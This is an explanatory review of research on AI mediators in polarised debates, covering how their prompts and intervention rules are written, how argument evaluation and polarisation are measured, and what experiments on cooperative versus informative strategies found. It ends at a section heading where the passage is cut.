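# AI mediators in contentious debates: do prompted dialogue strategies change how people judge arguments?

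## What an AI mediator is, how its prompt is written, and what experiments measure

An AI mediator is a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that joins a dispute between people as a third party. It does not delete what they write or decide who is right. Whoever sets it up gives it written instructions, called a dialogue strategy, which might tell it to accommodate both sides, press them, ask questions or supply arguments that nobody has raised. Researchers have tested several strategies since about 2022, often hoping to calm political quarrels. A narrower question is whether a strategy changes how people judge the arguments in a dispute and, if so, whether they judge them better or worse.

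### One quarrel, four roles

Suppose two strangers are arguing about gun laws on an online forum. Ruth writes that anyone who opposes background checks on private sales cares more about a hobby than about dead children. Dale replies that people who have never owned a gun should stop writing laws about them, and that criminals do not fill in forms anyway.

An AI moderator checks these messages against the forum's rules. It might hide Ruth's message because of the insult or warn both participants, but it does nothing further. Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025) object in *From Moderation to Mediation* that removal and punishment suppress hostile speech but leave its causes in place, so the hostility can return.

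An AI mediator leaves both messages in place and adds its own, addressed to Ruth and Dale together. It might point out that both seem to want fewer shootings but differ on whether a check at a private sale would stop the people who commit them, and ask each of them what evidence would count. Li and colleagues divide this work into judging and steering. The model first reads the thread to identify unfair claims, emotional triggers and points of escalation. It then steers by writing a message intended to reduce the hostility and bring the two back to what they disagree about. Many researchers call such a program a facilitator.

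An AI debate partner talks only with Ruth, not with Dale, and usually argues the opposing side. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype of this kind called CONSIDER. One AI agent asks the user what she believes, why, and how strongly, then gives her a summary to confirm or correct. Another agent writes a profile of someone with contrary values, and a third argues from that profile. The profile is fixed in advance because a chatbot that improvises its opposition may drift towards the user's own wording, and she would then be arguing against a reversed version of her own framing.

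A drafting assistant suggests rewordings of a message before the writer sends it. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, built one on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. They tested it with 1,574 people in the United States, each paired with someone who held a different view on gun regulation. In some pairs, one person had the assistant. On every other turn, it intercepted that person's message if it was longer than four words and offered three rewordings: one restated the partner's point, one affirmed the partner's right to a different view, and one was simply more polite. The writer could send any of these, edit them or keep the original, and the partner saw only the message that was sent.

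These differences limit how far a finding about one role applies to another. When a debate partner changes Ruth's view of an argument, it is her only opponent, and no human adversary is watching. A mediator deals with two people and writes a much smaller share of the words. A drafting assistant changes what one person reads from another. Much of the evidence on AI and argument comes from debate partners and may not carry over to mediators.

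### System prompts, and two meanings of "prompt-tuned"

People in a chat see their own messages and the model's. The model also receives a system prompt, which they do not see. The software places this text before the conversation each time the model produces a message. The prompt can be a couple of words or pages of rules and examples. *Deliberate Lab* (Qian, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source platform for live group experiments on which a researcher can set up a mediator with the words "ensure politeness".

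A researcher who has "prompt-tuned" a mediator has usually rewritten its prompt until the model behaved as intended. In machine learning, the term also has a technical meaning. An optimisation program puts a short series of numerical vectors where the words of a prompt would go and adjusts them until the model scores well on a set of training examples. People can't read these vectors as sentences. Neither method changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine what it writes. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training on examples or people's ratings. Experiments that compare dialogue strategies mostly rely on rewriting the prompt.

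Some AI mediators are trained for the task. The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system, collects people's opinions, drafts a statement of their common ground and revises it in response to their criticisms. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports experiments with 5,734 participants, who preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators. Prompting requires far fewer resources than training, and anyone who can read the prompt can inspect the strategy, but it gives developers less control over the model. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues, who built CONSIDER from prompts alone, acknowledge that prompts have limited influence on a model's deeper tendencies and suggest that fine-tuning may be more reliable.

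Prompting also helps experimenters isolate the effect of a strategy. If two mediators run on the same model and differ only in their prompts, a difference in results suggests that the strategy made the difference. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which groups of three had five minutes to discuss, with a mediator, how to split real donation money among charities. Participants had differing preferences, but the task was not a polarised debate. One experiment gave three models the same prompt. The other gave a single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, two different prompts and added a condition with no mediator. Only the second experiment tests strategy, and its results apply to the strategies as that 2025 model carried them out.

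### How a strategy becomes a prompt

Designers base such a prompt on a theory of why conversations go wrong. Argyle and colleagues based their three rewordings on research on listening, which links feeling understood to better social outcomes. Other designers start from theories of conflict, such as the Thomas-Kilmann scheme, which sorts ways of handling a dispute by how assertive and cooperative they are. A theory may also concern missing content. The bot in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) follows an informing strategy, adding perspectives that the participants have left out.

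The project page *AI-Powered Discussion Facilitation* describes a live system that two researchers, Mirta Galesic and Joshua Becker, helped to develop. The team started from the established use of third parties in negotiation and mediation, and drew ten types of intervention from the literature, including validating emotions, taking the other person's perspective, bridging, finding common ground and citing what most people do. In the live study, which the page lists as ongoing, two people who actually disagree about a political or non-political topic discuss it by text while the AI follows the conversation. A survey from the same project put AI and human labels on identical messages.

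The next step is to turn each type of intervention into instructions about what the model must and must not write. Bridging, for instance, rests on the idea that people in a dispute lose sight of aims they share, so a prompt for it could require one sentence that names a concern both people have voiced. In the *AI-Powered Discussion Facilitation* system, each type has its own prompt, with rules on tone and on treating both sides evenly. The model must not imply that one participant is more justified than the other, repeat the same sentence structure or use em-dashes. The em-dash ban helps keep style consistent across types. If validating messages were breezy and bridging messages were stiff, researchers couldn't tell whether people had reacted to the content or the style.

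The rule against favouring one side has larger consequences. It keeps the mediator neutral between the two people, but it also prevents the mediator from telling them that one argument is better than another, which matters a good deal if the aim is to improve how they judge arguments. In the quarrel about guns, the mediator would break the rule by granting that Dale has a point about criminals and paperwork, even if Dale's point were excellent and Ruth's reply weak. The mediator may credit both of them or neither.

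Designers then add examples. Parisi and colleagues wrote a summarising prompt that pairs each required behaviour with a sample sentence. For instance, the instruction to name a tension neutrally comes with a remark about the tension between concentrating the money and spreading it. Under the same prompt, the mediator may not suggest amounts, evaluate ideas, take sides or introduce its own arguments, and it may write at most three sentences. Models can pick up a pattern from a few examples without any change to their weights, an ability called few-shot learning. Argyle and colleagues describe it as an important advance in the models they built on.

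### When the mediator speaks

Timing was harder to get right than wording in early versions of Deliberate Lab, the platform that the Galesic and Becker system adapts. The AI agents answered nearly every message, so Qian and colleagues made the model fill in a field, before each possible message, stating whether it should respond. They also added a delay that imitates human typing speed, because faster models had begun to dominate the conversation. Parisi and colleagues gave their mediators a strict version of the field, with instructions to stay silent if in doubt and to let at least a few participant messages pass between interventions.

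The *AI-Powered Discussion Facilitation* system uses triggers. Its main agent, the Facilitator, may post only when one of these things happens:

- one person argues back against what the other has said
- someone sounds frustrated or brushes the other person off
- a claim arrives with nothing to back it up, or tells only half the story
- both people keep repeating their own positions and ignore the other's

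The mediator posts nothing if the two participants have already reached a real resolution. After each intervention, it must wait for at least eight participant messages before posting again, and a cap limits the total number of interventions per session.

The waiting rule restricts the Facilitator more than it might seem to. In a chat between two people who disagree, almost any message contains a rebuttal, so the first trigger alone would let the Facilitator speak nearly all the time. With the gap of eight messages, each person writes about four messages between interventions. A forty-message conversation therefore has room for at most five interventions, so any effect a strategy has must come from a few short remarks.

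The third trigger is in some tension with the neutrality rule. To detect an unsupported claim, the model has to assess whose claim lacks support, then write a message that does not let either person guess its assessment. Li and colleagues build the same private assessment into their judging task. Whether a model can keep this assessment out of the public message has to be tested, because it cannot be determined from the prompt alone.

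A second agent, the Assistant, encourages both people to participate. It counts the words each person has written over a moving window of recent messages, and when one has written fewer than roughly half as many as the other, it invites the quieter person to say more. If both stop writing for a set time, it restarts the conversation without mentioning the pause. Before posting, it checks whether the Facilitator has just spoken, so that the two people do not receive two AI messages in a row. Using two agents keeps each prompt simple, but the Assistant's invitations may themselves change how a conversation goes. A comparison therefore isolates the effect of the Facilitator's strategy only if the groups without that strategy also have the Assistant.

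### Checking that the model followed the prompt

A model may not follow its prompt, so Argyle and colleagues checked their drafting assistant by comparing 899 original messages with the rewordings that participants chose instead. The rewordings contained more hedges, agreement, acknowledgement, positive emotion and first-person wording, which are markers of conversational receptiveness (wording that signals openness to another view). The mix of topics stayed practically the same, as the assistant's designers intended when they set out to change only the tone.

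Parisi and colleagues checked whether a mediator followed its prompt. Their second prompt listed six ways a group discussion can fail, each with a remedy, and required the model to record the failure it saw and the remedy it chose. The model recorded uneven participation 277 times. It chose to invite the quieter members to contribute in 251 of those cases and chose no remedy in the other 26. It recorded that a group was stuck between two options 253 times, and chose to explore a compromise in 237 of those cases. Because the model assigned these labels itself, they show that it usually chose the remedy that matched the failure it recorded, but not whether the discussion had really failed in that way or whether the message the group read carried out the remedy. Human raters who read the messages without knowing the prompt would give a stronger test.

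### Agreeing with a conclusion and rating an argument

Once a mediator behaves as intended, the experimenter has to decide whether to measure changes in people's opinions or how they judge arguments, which are different things. Someone who wants to abolish the death penalty should still rate this argument as worthless: "My neighbour dislikes the death penalty. Therefore, it should be abolished." A supporter of the death penalty can also find an argument against it strong and remain a supporter, because he thinks other considerations outweigh it. An example is the argument, used in the experiments Edwards and Smith (1996) reported in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, that the death penalty should be abolished because executions carry a chance of killing innocent people.

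Argument evaluation means judging how strong an argument is, whether or not one agrees with it. Experiments on AI and disagreement measure it alongside several other outcomes, and an intervention can change one outcome without changing the others.

| Outcome | What participants do | How researchers score it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived argument strength | Rate how convincing, believable and important an argument is | Average of the ratings |
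| Myside bias | Rate equally good arguments for both sides | Average for their own side minus average for the other side |
| Issue polarisation | Mark their position on an opinion scale, for example from 1 to 7 | Distance from the middle of the scale |
| Affective polarisation | Rate their feelings towards people on each side, often on a "thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) | Coldness towards the other side, or the gap between the two ratings |
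| Intellectual humility | Answer questions on whether their own view could be wrong, or hold a conversation that a rater reads | Average of the answers, or the rater's score |

Perceived argument strength includes believability, and people find claims more believable when they already accept them, so the ratings partly reflect prior agreement. Edwards and Smith used a stricter measure. They asked participants to rate only "the extent to which the conclusion follows from the premise", and reminded them that this has nothing to do with whether the conclusion is true. The two measures may give different results for the same mediator.

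Measuring issue polarisation has a different weakness, which is that a change in someone's score doesn't show why it changed. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues take the case of someone who moves from 7 to 4 on a scale about immigration after a short talk with an AI. That person may have reconsidered, but they may also have tired of the conversation, yielded to social pressure or deferred to a machine that sounded knowledgeable. People can also move to the middle and still despise each other over small differences, so researchers measure affective polarisation separately. Both kinds of polarisation can do harm. Hruschka and Appel (2026), who apply research on human conversation to chatbots, link polarisation to weaker responses to climate change and COVID-19.

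Humility is the hardest outcome to measure. CONSIDER includes a related score, which its designers call epistemic humility. A language model reads the transcript and rates how far the user acknowledged uncertainty, recognised the limits of their knowledge and engaged seriously with counter-arguments. The score measures humble wording, but people hedge out of courtesy as well as doubt. Another measure, discernment, is whether people still rate strong arguments above weak ones.

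### How large is an effect?

Studies in this field report their results in two main units. The first is the effect size d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average. In *The Challenge of Debunking Health Misinformation in Dynamic Social Media Conversations*, an experiment on public masking during COVID-19, readers who saw only a user's false claims gave that user's arguments an average strength of 2.75. Readers who also saw a correction gave them 1.95. The difference of 0.80, with standard deviations of 1.59 and 1.26, gives a d of 0.55 (written with a minus sign because the corrected group's average was lower). By convention, a d of about 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.55 means that roughly 71 per cent of the corrected group rated the arguments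 below the other group's average. At 0.2 the figure would be 58 per cent, and with no difference between the groups it would be 50 per cent.

Percentage points are differences on a scale from 0 to 100. A rise from 50 to 54 is 4 percentage points, but an increase of 8 per cent. In the study by Argyle and colleagues, people whose partner had received at least one suggested rewording rated the quality of the conversation 4 percentage points higher than people in ordinary chats. Converting percentage points to d means dividing by the standard deviation of the scores. A rise of 4 points is a d of 0.2 if the standard deviation is 20 points, and 0.4 if it is 10.

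Detecting small effects also requires large samples. The number of groups needed grows with 1/d², so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many groups. Parisi and colleagues recruited 258 people for an experiment meant to detect an effect of 0.35, and 796 for one meant to detect an effect of 0.19. A smaller study that finds no difference between two prompts may have had too few participants to detect one.

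### Why people misjudge the other side's arguments

A mediator can try to correct myside bias. In the 1979 study that made this bias famous, Lord, Ross and Lepper showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty two pieces of research, one suggesting that executions deter murder and one suggesting that they do not. Each group found the research on its own side more convincing and reported holding more extreme views afterward.

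To find out how this happens, Edwards and Smith surveyed 112 students at the University of Michigan on 45 issues and chose seven that divided opinion about evenly, including the death penalty, parental consent for abortion, and hitting children. Four to six weeks later, 54 students rated the strength of a one-premise argument for each side of every issue on a scale from 1 to 7. Across all participants, the two sets of arguments were rated about equally strong, at 3.53 and 3.57. But on five of the seven issues, students with firm views rated an argument against their own position about half as strong as one in its favour. They did so despite an explicit warning that agreement and strength are different.

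On the same five issues, the students spent longer reading the arguments they disliked, and when they listed their thoughts about a conclusion they rejected, they wrote mostly refutations. Edwards and Smith concluded that people take a welcome argument more or less as it stands but deliberately search their memory for material that undermines an unwelcome one, and that what they find lowers their rating of it. On several of the issues, the two kinds of argument clearly prompted different numbers of thoughts. Edwards and Smith contrasted their account with a simpler one, in which people just have more arguments for their own side in memory, but that alone should have produced about the same number of thoughts for both.

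Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, used arguments from real organisations and party platforms, including the National Rifle Association and the NAACP, which are closer to political debate than one-sentence arguments. In two experiments with 126 and 136 students at Stony Brook University, each participant rated four arguments for and four against either gun control or affirmative action, from 0 to 100. The researchers repeatedly told participants to put their feelings aside and be fair, and warned them that they would have to explain the controversy to other students. Participants still tended to rate arguments that matched their existing views as stronger. An AI mediator that only reminds people to be fair would be repeating an instruction that did not prevent this bias in these experiments.

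Taber and Lodge also tested whether biased reading makes opinions more extreme. They doubted the evidence from 1979 because its participants had only reported how far they thought their opinions had moved, and several later studies that measured opinions before and after had found no such shift. Taber and Lodge used a six-question attitude scale, which left more room for movement than a single question, and did find a shift. The most knowledgeable third of those who rated arguments on affirmative action finished with opinions that were on average 27 per cent more extreme, although everyone had read a balanced set of arguments. Participants who rated the arguments even-handedly did not show this shift.

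Myside bias may not always be a mistake. Taber and Lodge have some sympathy with the view that a person who has thought hard about an issue may reasonably trust her own conclusions over a campaign group's leaflet. They also have sympathy with the opposing view that rational updating requires people to assess new evidence independently of what they already believe, since someone who interprets every argument to fit her opinion cannot learn from any of them. An AI mediator that lowers myside bias may therefore be correcting an error or talking people out of well-founded scepticism, and the bias score alone is not enough to tell which.

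An experiment's results also depend on who takes part. In most of Taber and Lodge's comparisons, the bias was strongest among people with firm views and good political knowledge, while those with weak views or little knowledge often showed hardly any. People who don't care much about the topic have little bias for a mediator to reduce, so a null result with them would not show how the mediator might affect Ruth and Dale.

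## The case that a cooperative manner gets arguments a fairer hearing

Some of the unfairness in how people judge opposing arguments may come from how those arguments are presented. Ruth's message about background checks implies that checks on private sales would save children's lives, but it also accuses people like Dale of not caring whether children die. Dale can spend his whole reply on the accusation and feel that he has answered her without weighing her argument.

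Edwards and Smith found that people search their memory for material against an argument they dislike. An insult gives them an easy target. A cooperative mediator is meant to remove that target by restating each argument without the insult. It also acknowledges what each person cares about, because a person who feels understood has less to defend. Research on human conversation lends this some support. According to Roos, Koudenburg and Postmes, in *Dealing with disagreement*, people are more outspoken and less responsive in online text discussions than face to face, which can add to the impression that a group is polarised. To separate the effect of these habits from that of the medium, the researchers reproduced text-based and face-to-face discussions in both formats and showed them to uninformed observers. If online disputes look worse than they are because people are less diplomatic in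 text, a mediator might restore some of that diplomacy.

On this view, Ruth should rate Dale's point about criminals and paperwork more highly after a cooperative mediator has spoken, even though the point itself has not changed. She does not have to agree with his conclusion.

But a hostile manner can't fully explain the bias. Edwards and Smith's students marked down single-sentence arguments that contained no insults, and Taber and Lodge found the same bias when people privately read material from campaign groups and party platforms. A cooperative mediator can at most remove the part of the bias that hostility adds.

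### Five ways to handle a dispute

"Be cooperative" is too vague for a prompt, so several research teams have turned to the Thomas-Kilmann model, which Kenneth Thomas and Ralph Kilmann developed in the 1970s to describe how people behave in conflicts. It has two axes. As Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, define them, assertiveness is how far someone tries to satisfy their own concerns, and cooperativeness is how far they try to satisfy the other party's. The axes are separate, so a person can be high on both. Five combinations have names, and in the quarrel about guns a mediator using each of them might write something like this:

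| Mode | Assertiveness | Cooperativeness | Message to Ruth and Dale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing | High | Low | "You're both off the point. What matters is whether checks keep guns from people barred from owning them, so answer that." |
| Collaborating | High | High | "Ruth wants fewer shootings and Dale wants rules that criminals can't ignore. What kind of check would do both?" |
| Compromising | Moderate | Moderate | "Could you settle on checks for sales between strangers, but none for transfers within a family?" |
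| Avoiding | Low | Low | "This is a painful subject. It may be best to leave it for today." |
| Accommodating | Low | High | "Ruth, your anger about these deaths makes sense. Dale, so does your worry about rules written by people who don't know guns." |

The model doesn't fit a mediator well, because it describes people who have something at stake. Unlike Dale, a mediator has no concerns of its own to assert, or at least shouldn't. An assertive mediator has to push something else, such as its own reading of the dispute or a settlement it favours, and both are hard to reconcile with a rule against taking sides.

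The five messages also differ in content. The compromising mediator proposes a deal, the collaborating one sets a problem to solve, and the accommodating one only offers acknowledgement. If one works better than another, comparing the modes won't show whether its tone or its content is the reason.

### Cooperative mediators and their readers

Govers, Velloso and colleagues (2024) gave these modes to AI mediators in *AI-Driven Mediation Strategies for Audience Depolarisation in Online Debates*, and much of the later work builds on their experiment. Most people who come across a quarrel on social media only read it, and they can come away with a more extreme opinion or an exaggerated sense of how far apart the people arguing are. Govers and colleagues wanted to reduce both effects. According to *Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online* (2024), their participants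 were Americans who reviewed polarising threads with comments from humans and AI mediators.

The highly cooperative strategies scored higher on perceived argument strength. An accommodating mediator was three times as likely as no mediator to depolarise the audience, while the forceful and compromising strategies did poorly. However, readers who had the compromising mediator were 22.2 per cent more likely than those without a mediator to believe that the debaters could reach a consensus.

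Those last two results are compatible, because a reader who sees a possible deal in the thread may well conclude that the debaters could accept it, yet have no reason to change her own opinion. But the two are easy to conflate, and *From Divergence to Consensus* (2025) credits the highly cooperative strategies with both depolarising discussions and making consensus seem achievable. Compromising is in the middle of both axes, so its success with expected consensus only weakly supports the idea that more cooperation is better.

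Both figures are relative, so their importance depends on the starting point. Three times as many readers moderating their views could mean 6 per cent with a mediator against 2 per cent without one, or 60 per cent against 20. If half the readers without a mediator expected a consensus, an increase of 22.2 per cent would bring the share to about 61 per cent.

The readers seem to have been rating the mediator's own arguments, which matters a great deal for the question of a fairer hearing. Govers and colleagues treat the strength score as a sign that cooperative mediators offer more persuasive arguments, and they use it to compare one strategy with another. When they compare a mediator with no mediator, they use depolarisation and expected consensus, which readers can report with or without a mediator.

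If so, the experiment shows that readers find a cooperative mediator more convincing than a forceful one, but not that they give the debaters' arguments a fairer hearing. Ruth could think the mediator had put things very well and still regard Dale's argument as rubbish. The depolarisation result is more relevant because it concerns what readers thought about the issue. However, they may have simply followed a mediator they found convincing, without reconsidering the debaters' arguments. They were also watching other people quarrel, and could only guess how the debaters would have taken the mediator's messages.

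### When language models play the disputants

Later work with the Thomas-Kilmann modes has mostly used simulations in which language models play both the disputants and the mediator. In these studies, the researchers assigned the modes to the disputants. The results therefore show what happens when the parties behave cooperatively, as a mediator would like them to, but provide little evidence about how the mediator itself should behave.

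Chen and colleagues generated more than 14,000 simulated mediations from 330 real civil disputes in a database released by the Supreme People's Court of China. Each mediation ran through five stages, from a shared briefing to a final proposal, with up to five rounds of bargaining. It succeeded only if every party accepted the result. The table shows the results when all parties in a dispute had the same mode. Satisfaction and consensus are scored from 0 to 100.

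| Mode of all parties | Success rate | Consensus | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None assigned | 82% | 70.96 | 54.77 |
| Collaborating | 99% | 76.25 | 61.10 |
| Compromising | 99% | 75.25 | 58.67 |
| Accommodating | 97% | 75.50 | 53.35 |
| Avoiding | 37% | 60.75 | 44.73 |
| Competing | 11% | 33.00 | 35.00 |

The researchers also tried giving a mode to just one party. A single competing party cut the success rate from 82 to 29 per cent, whereas a single accommodating party raised it only to 88. In a dispute that would probably have settled anyway, a mediator therefore has more to gain by calming a combative party than by making an easy-going one even more agreeable.

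Parties assigned an accommodating mode reached a high level of consensus but were slightly less satisfied than parties with no assigned mode. Chen and colleagues call this surface-level consensus, in which people agree outwardly while setting aside what they want. Dale might likewise concede Ruth's argument to keep the peace, without weighing it or thinking it any stronger.

Satisfaction is also the least reliable of these measures. The model's satisfaction scores agreed with those of legal experts at 0.358, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the experts agreed with each other no better than that. So the gap of about eight points between accommodating and collaborating parties is more believable than the gap of one and a half points between accommodating parties and those with no mode.

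In *ProMediate*, Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025) compared two AI mediators on six negotiation exercises from Harvard Law School's teaching materials. One followed simple prompts about when and how to speak. The other, which they call socially intelligent, first looked for misunderstandings, strong emotions, faulty reasoning and breakdowns in communication, then chose among several mediation strategies. The researchers measured the change in agreement by comparing the last ten turns of each conversation with the first ten.

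Without a mediator, agreement rose by 18.74 percentage points among accommodating participants and by 6.83 among competing ones. With the socially intelligent mediator, the gains were 22.59 and 10.65. The mediator added just under four points in both cases, while whether participants were accommodating or competing made a difference of about twelve. When participants avoided the contentious topics, agreement rose less with the mediator (13.25 points) than without one (17.49). The participants' willingness to cooperate therefore mattered more than the mediator's skill, though each average covers only 30 conversations and the smaller differences may be noise.

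In *SoCRATES*, Yun, Park and colleagues (2026) built 40 scenarios from real conflicts and kept only those that simulated parties had failed to resolve in three attempts on their own. This makes the test harder, because mediators get less credit for disputes that would have settled without them. The best of the eight AI mediators tested, GPT-5.4-mini, removed an average of 34.4 per cent of the remaining disagreement across all the conditions.

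Telling the parties to compete lowered the mediators' scores by 18.9 to 64.1 points. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes a mediator can help hostile parties agree, although these results are for particular models from early 2026 with one set of prompts. Telling the parties to accommodate lowered the scores almost as much, by 13.8 to 66.8 points, which is odd if cooperation always helps. Accommodating parties may settle what they can by themselves and leave the mediator little to add. They may also keep deferring and never say what they want, which would make mediation harder because the mediators in this test had to infer the parties' private preferences from the conversation.

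All these simulations measure agreement and how people reach it. None measures how strong a disputant finds the other side's argument, and the accommodating parties can agree without finding it strong.

### Respectful opponents get better replies

In an experiment by Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen, published in *Science Advances* in 2025, real people debated an AI instead of watching a debate. Each participant wrote a social media post about a political issue that mattered to them, and GPT-4 supplied a counterargument, according to King's College London's *The key to better online debate* (2025). The Decoder's *Respect instead of sarcasm* reports that the 3,303 participants came from the United States and the United Kingdom and took part between July and August 2023.

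The researchers varied the counterargument's tone and whether it supported its claims with evidence, showed a willingness to compromise, or displayed a party allegiance. They then assessed the quality of participants' replies. A respectful tone, evidence and a willingness to compromise each improved the replies, while party allegiance made no clear difference. Together, the favourable features roughly doubled the chance of a good reply. Participants also became more open to other viewpoints, though their attitudes to the issues didn't change.

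One problem with the Thomas-Kilmann modes is that an accommodating mediator and a compromising one differ in several ways at once. This design let the researchers vary tone separately from the offer of a compromise. Tone had an effect of its own, which is the best evidence so far that delivery matters.

The lack of attitude change does not count against the view, since people can give an argument a fair hearing and keep their opinion. It is harder to reconcile with the 2024 experiment, in which readers became less polarised. Differences between the participants may explain this. Those who answered GPT-4 had picked an issue they cared about, and people rarely give up such opinions after one exchange. Those who read a thread between other people may have cared less about the issue. In the University of Copenhagen's *How we can improve online political debates* (2025), the researchers conclude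 only that a better tone doesn't necessarily change what people think about an issue.

People can also write better replies without judging an argument more fairly. They tend to return the tone they receive, so Dale might answer a respectful Ruth respectfully and think no better of her argument. The substance of the replies improved too, and the greater openness to other views suggests that some participants were listening. But openness to opposing views in general is a looser measure than a rating of the particular argument someone has just read. Part of the gain also came from evidence, which concerns what an opponent says rather than how they say it. Experiments with receptive chatbots raise a similar doubt about tone. Hruschka and Appel found that a receptive chatbot made people feel warmer towards their opponents, but that opinions became less extreme with either style of argument.

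### Could readers simply be generous to a pleasant mediator?

People who like a speaker often rate everything about that speaker more highly, which psychologists call a halo effect. An accommodating mediator tells both people that their feelings make sense, and few readers will dislike it for that. If readers in the 2024 experiment were rating the mediator's own arguments, a halo effect alone could produce the higher strength scores, even if no one weighed the arguments more carefully.

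Observers prefer cooperative messages. In the first study of the *AI-Powered Discussion Facilitation* project, participants read heated conversations written by language models, each followed by one message from a facilitator, and rated the facilitator on qualities such as legitimacy, fairness and trustworthiness. Messages that validated people's emotions, built bridges or took the other person's perspective consistently got the highest ratings, while messages about what other people do or what the community expects got the lowest. Participants also rated effectiveness, but they judged it from a single message, without seeing what the two people did next.

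Those impressions may be a poor guide. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1, which also ran the mediators in their main comparison, rate the interventions from 1 to 5 on how well they dealt with the problems in the conversation. They then compared these ratings with how the trend in agreement changed after each intervention. The correlation was 0.01, practically zero, and agreement often fell immediately after an intervention that the model had rated highly. The researchers suggest that entrenched participants reject even good suggestions, and that good mediation can expose hidden disagreements before resolving them. For Ruth and Dale, the most useful message might be one that shows them exactly where they differ, even if neither enjoys reading it.

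That correlation could easily miss a real relationship, however, because nearly all the ratings were high and varied little. In the main comparison, the average ratings for both mediators fell between about 4.2 and 4.5 out of 5 under every mode. The judge was also a language model, and human readers may have noticed different things.

The 2024 results contain some evidence against a simple halo effect. If readers had just been generous to a mediator they liked, its scores should have risen on every measure. But the compromising mediator raised expectations of a consensus and did poorly at depolarising its readers. It is also not obvious why liking a mediator would by itself change a reader's position on the issue. Readers might trust a pleasant mediator and adopt the moderate view they think it holds, but that would be persuasion by the mediator and not a fairer hearing for the debaters.

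An experiment could separate these possibilities by keeping Ruth's and Dale's messages the same, changing only the mediator, and asking readers to rate the debaters' arguments. Some of those arguments should be deliberately bad, like the one about the neighbour who dislikes the death penalty. A mediator that only puts readers in a generous mood would raise the scores of both good and bad arguments. If cooperation gets arguments a fairer hearing, readers should give more credit to the other side's good arguments and still reject the bad ones.

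## The case that information, more than manner, moves people

On another view, Dale needs information, such as how often background checks stop sales to people who aren't allowed to own guns, and a courteous mediator who tells him nothing new won't change his mind. Stafford (2025), in *Language models are persuasive*, gives the most hopeful version of this view. Stafford argues that language models have no magic words. They change minds as people do, by citing evidence and making arguments, and facts that back up a claim matter more than the persuasive techniques psychologists have devised.

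The evidence comes from experiments in which researchers told chatbots to persuade people. Each chatbot talked with one person, as an AI debate partner does, and usually argued for a position the researchers had set. Because participants are randomly assigned to different prompts, these experiments can show how much each instruction changes opinions. The findings may also apply to mediators, since if a sympathetic manner adds little when a model is trying to change someone's mind, it probably won't change many minds when the model isn't trying.

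But these experiments can't show how Ruth and Dale would react to a third party who addresses both of them. Some mediators may not add arguments of their own, and one limited to five short interventions can present only a fraction of the facts that a persuader fits into a chat. The experiments also measure whether people agree with a conclusion, not how strong they find an argument.

### One case, argued in four ways

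Psychologists have long expected the format of a message to matter. The elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, describes two routes by which a message can persuade. On the central route, people put effort into the substance by asking questions, testing the reasons and thinking of objections. On the peripheral route, they pay little attention and rely on cues, such as whether the speaker sounds like an expert. The effort is called elaboration, and its likelihood depends on a person's motivation and ability. People elaborate more when they care about the issue, have no distractions and expect to have to reply. The model predicts that the central route produces larger and longer-lasting changes of opinion.

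A conversation should therefore persuade better than a leaflet, because people have to think to answer. But they can also put that effort into resisting. The refutations that Edwards and Smith's students wrote down were elaboration too. Motivational interviewing, which therapists also use, aims to avoid this resistance. The interviewer asks questions that lead people to voice their own reasons for changing, instead of confronting them with someone else's.

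Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, tested these ideas with GPT-4 in May 2024. One experiment, with 1,862 Americans, was about immigration. The other, with 1,819, was about teachers' political views in the classroom. GPT-4 argued against the position a participant had started with, in one of four ways:

- a generic message, with the wording generated afresh for each person
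- a microtargeted message, which drew on details such as the participant's age, religion, job and party without mentioning them
- a direct argument over six turns of conversation
- a motivational interview over six turns, in which GPT-4 had instructions not to introduce new arguments

The researchers expected each of these to work better than the one before it. Two control groups read or chatted about board games.

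The generic message, the microtargeted message, the direct argument and the motivational interview each shifted opinions by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, except that the motivational interview had no reliable effect on opinions about immigration. The generic message did about as well as the microtargeted message and the direct argument. The motivational interview was often the weakest, though it should have been the strongest if manner mattered more than information. People's willingness to vote for a candidate who held the chatbot's position shifted by similar amounts.

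To check that they had varied the presentation but not the substance, the researchers had a model summarize the main argument of each exchange in one sentence. These summaries overlapped heavily across the four conditions, although the full texts fell into distinct clusters. So the conditions presented much the same core argument in different ways, and opinions mostly moved by similar amounts, as the information view predicts. A one-sentence summary is a coarse check, though, because it would miss differences in how many facts supported the argument.

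Of the four, the motivational interview is closest to a mediator that only listens and asks questions, and its weak results suggest that such a mediator wouldn't shift many opinions. Yet it did shift opinions on education, where the model contributed no new arguments. Participants either supplied the reasons themselves or went along with an interviewer whose aim they could guess, and a strict version of the information view can't explain either possibility.

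The lack of a clear winner is also only weak evidence that the strategies work equally well. The study had enough participants to detect differences of 2 points or more, but the effects themselves were only 2.5 to 4 points. One strategy could therefore be 50% more effective than another without the difference being detected.

Shifting people's opinions did not reliably make them respect their opponents more. After receiving a single message, participants were closer to their opponents on the issue but did not rate them as more reasonable or worthy of respect. Only the two kinds of conversation about education raised those ratings, possibly because GPT-4 often argued for tolerance on that topic.

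### Eight strategies on 707 issues

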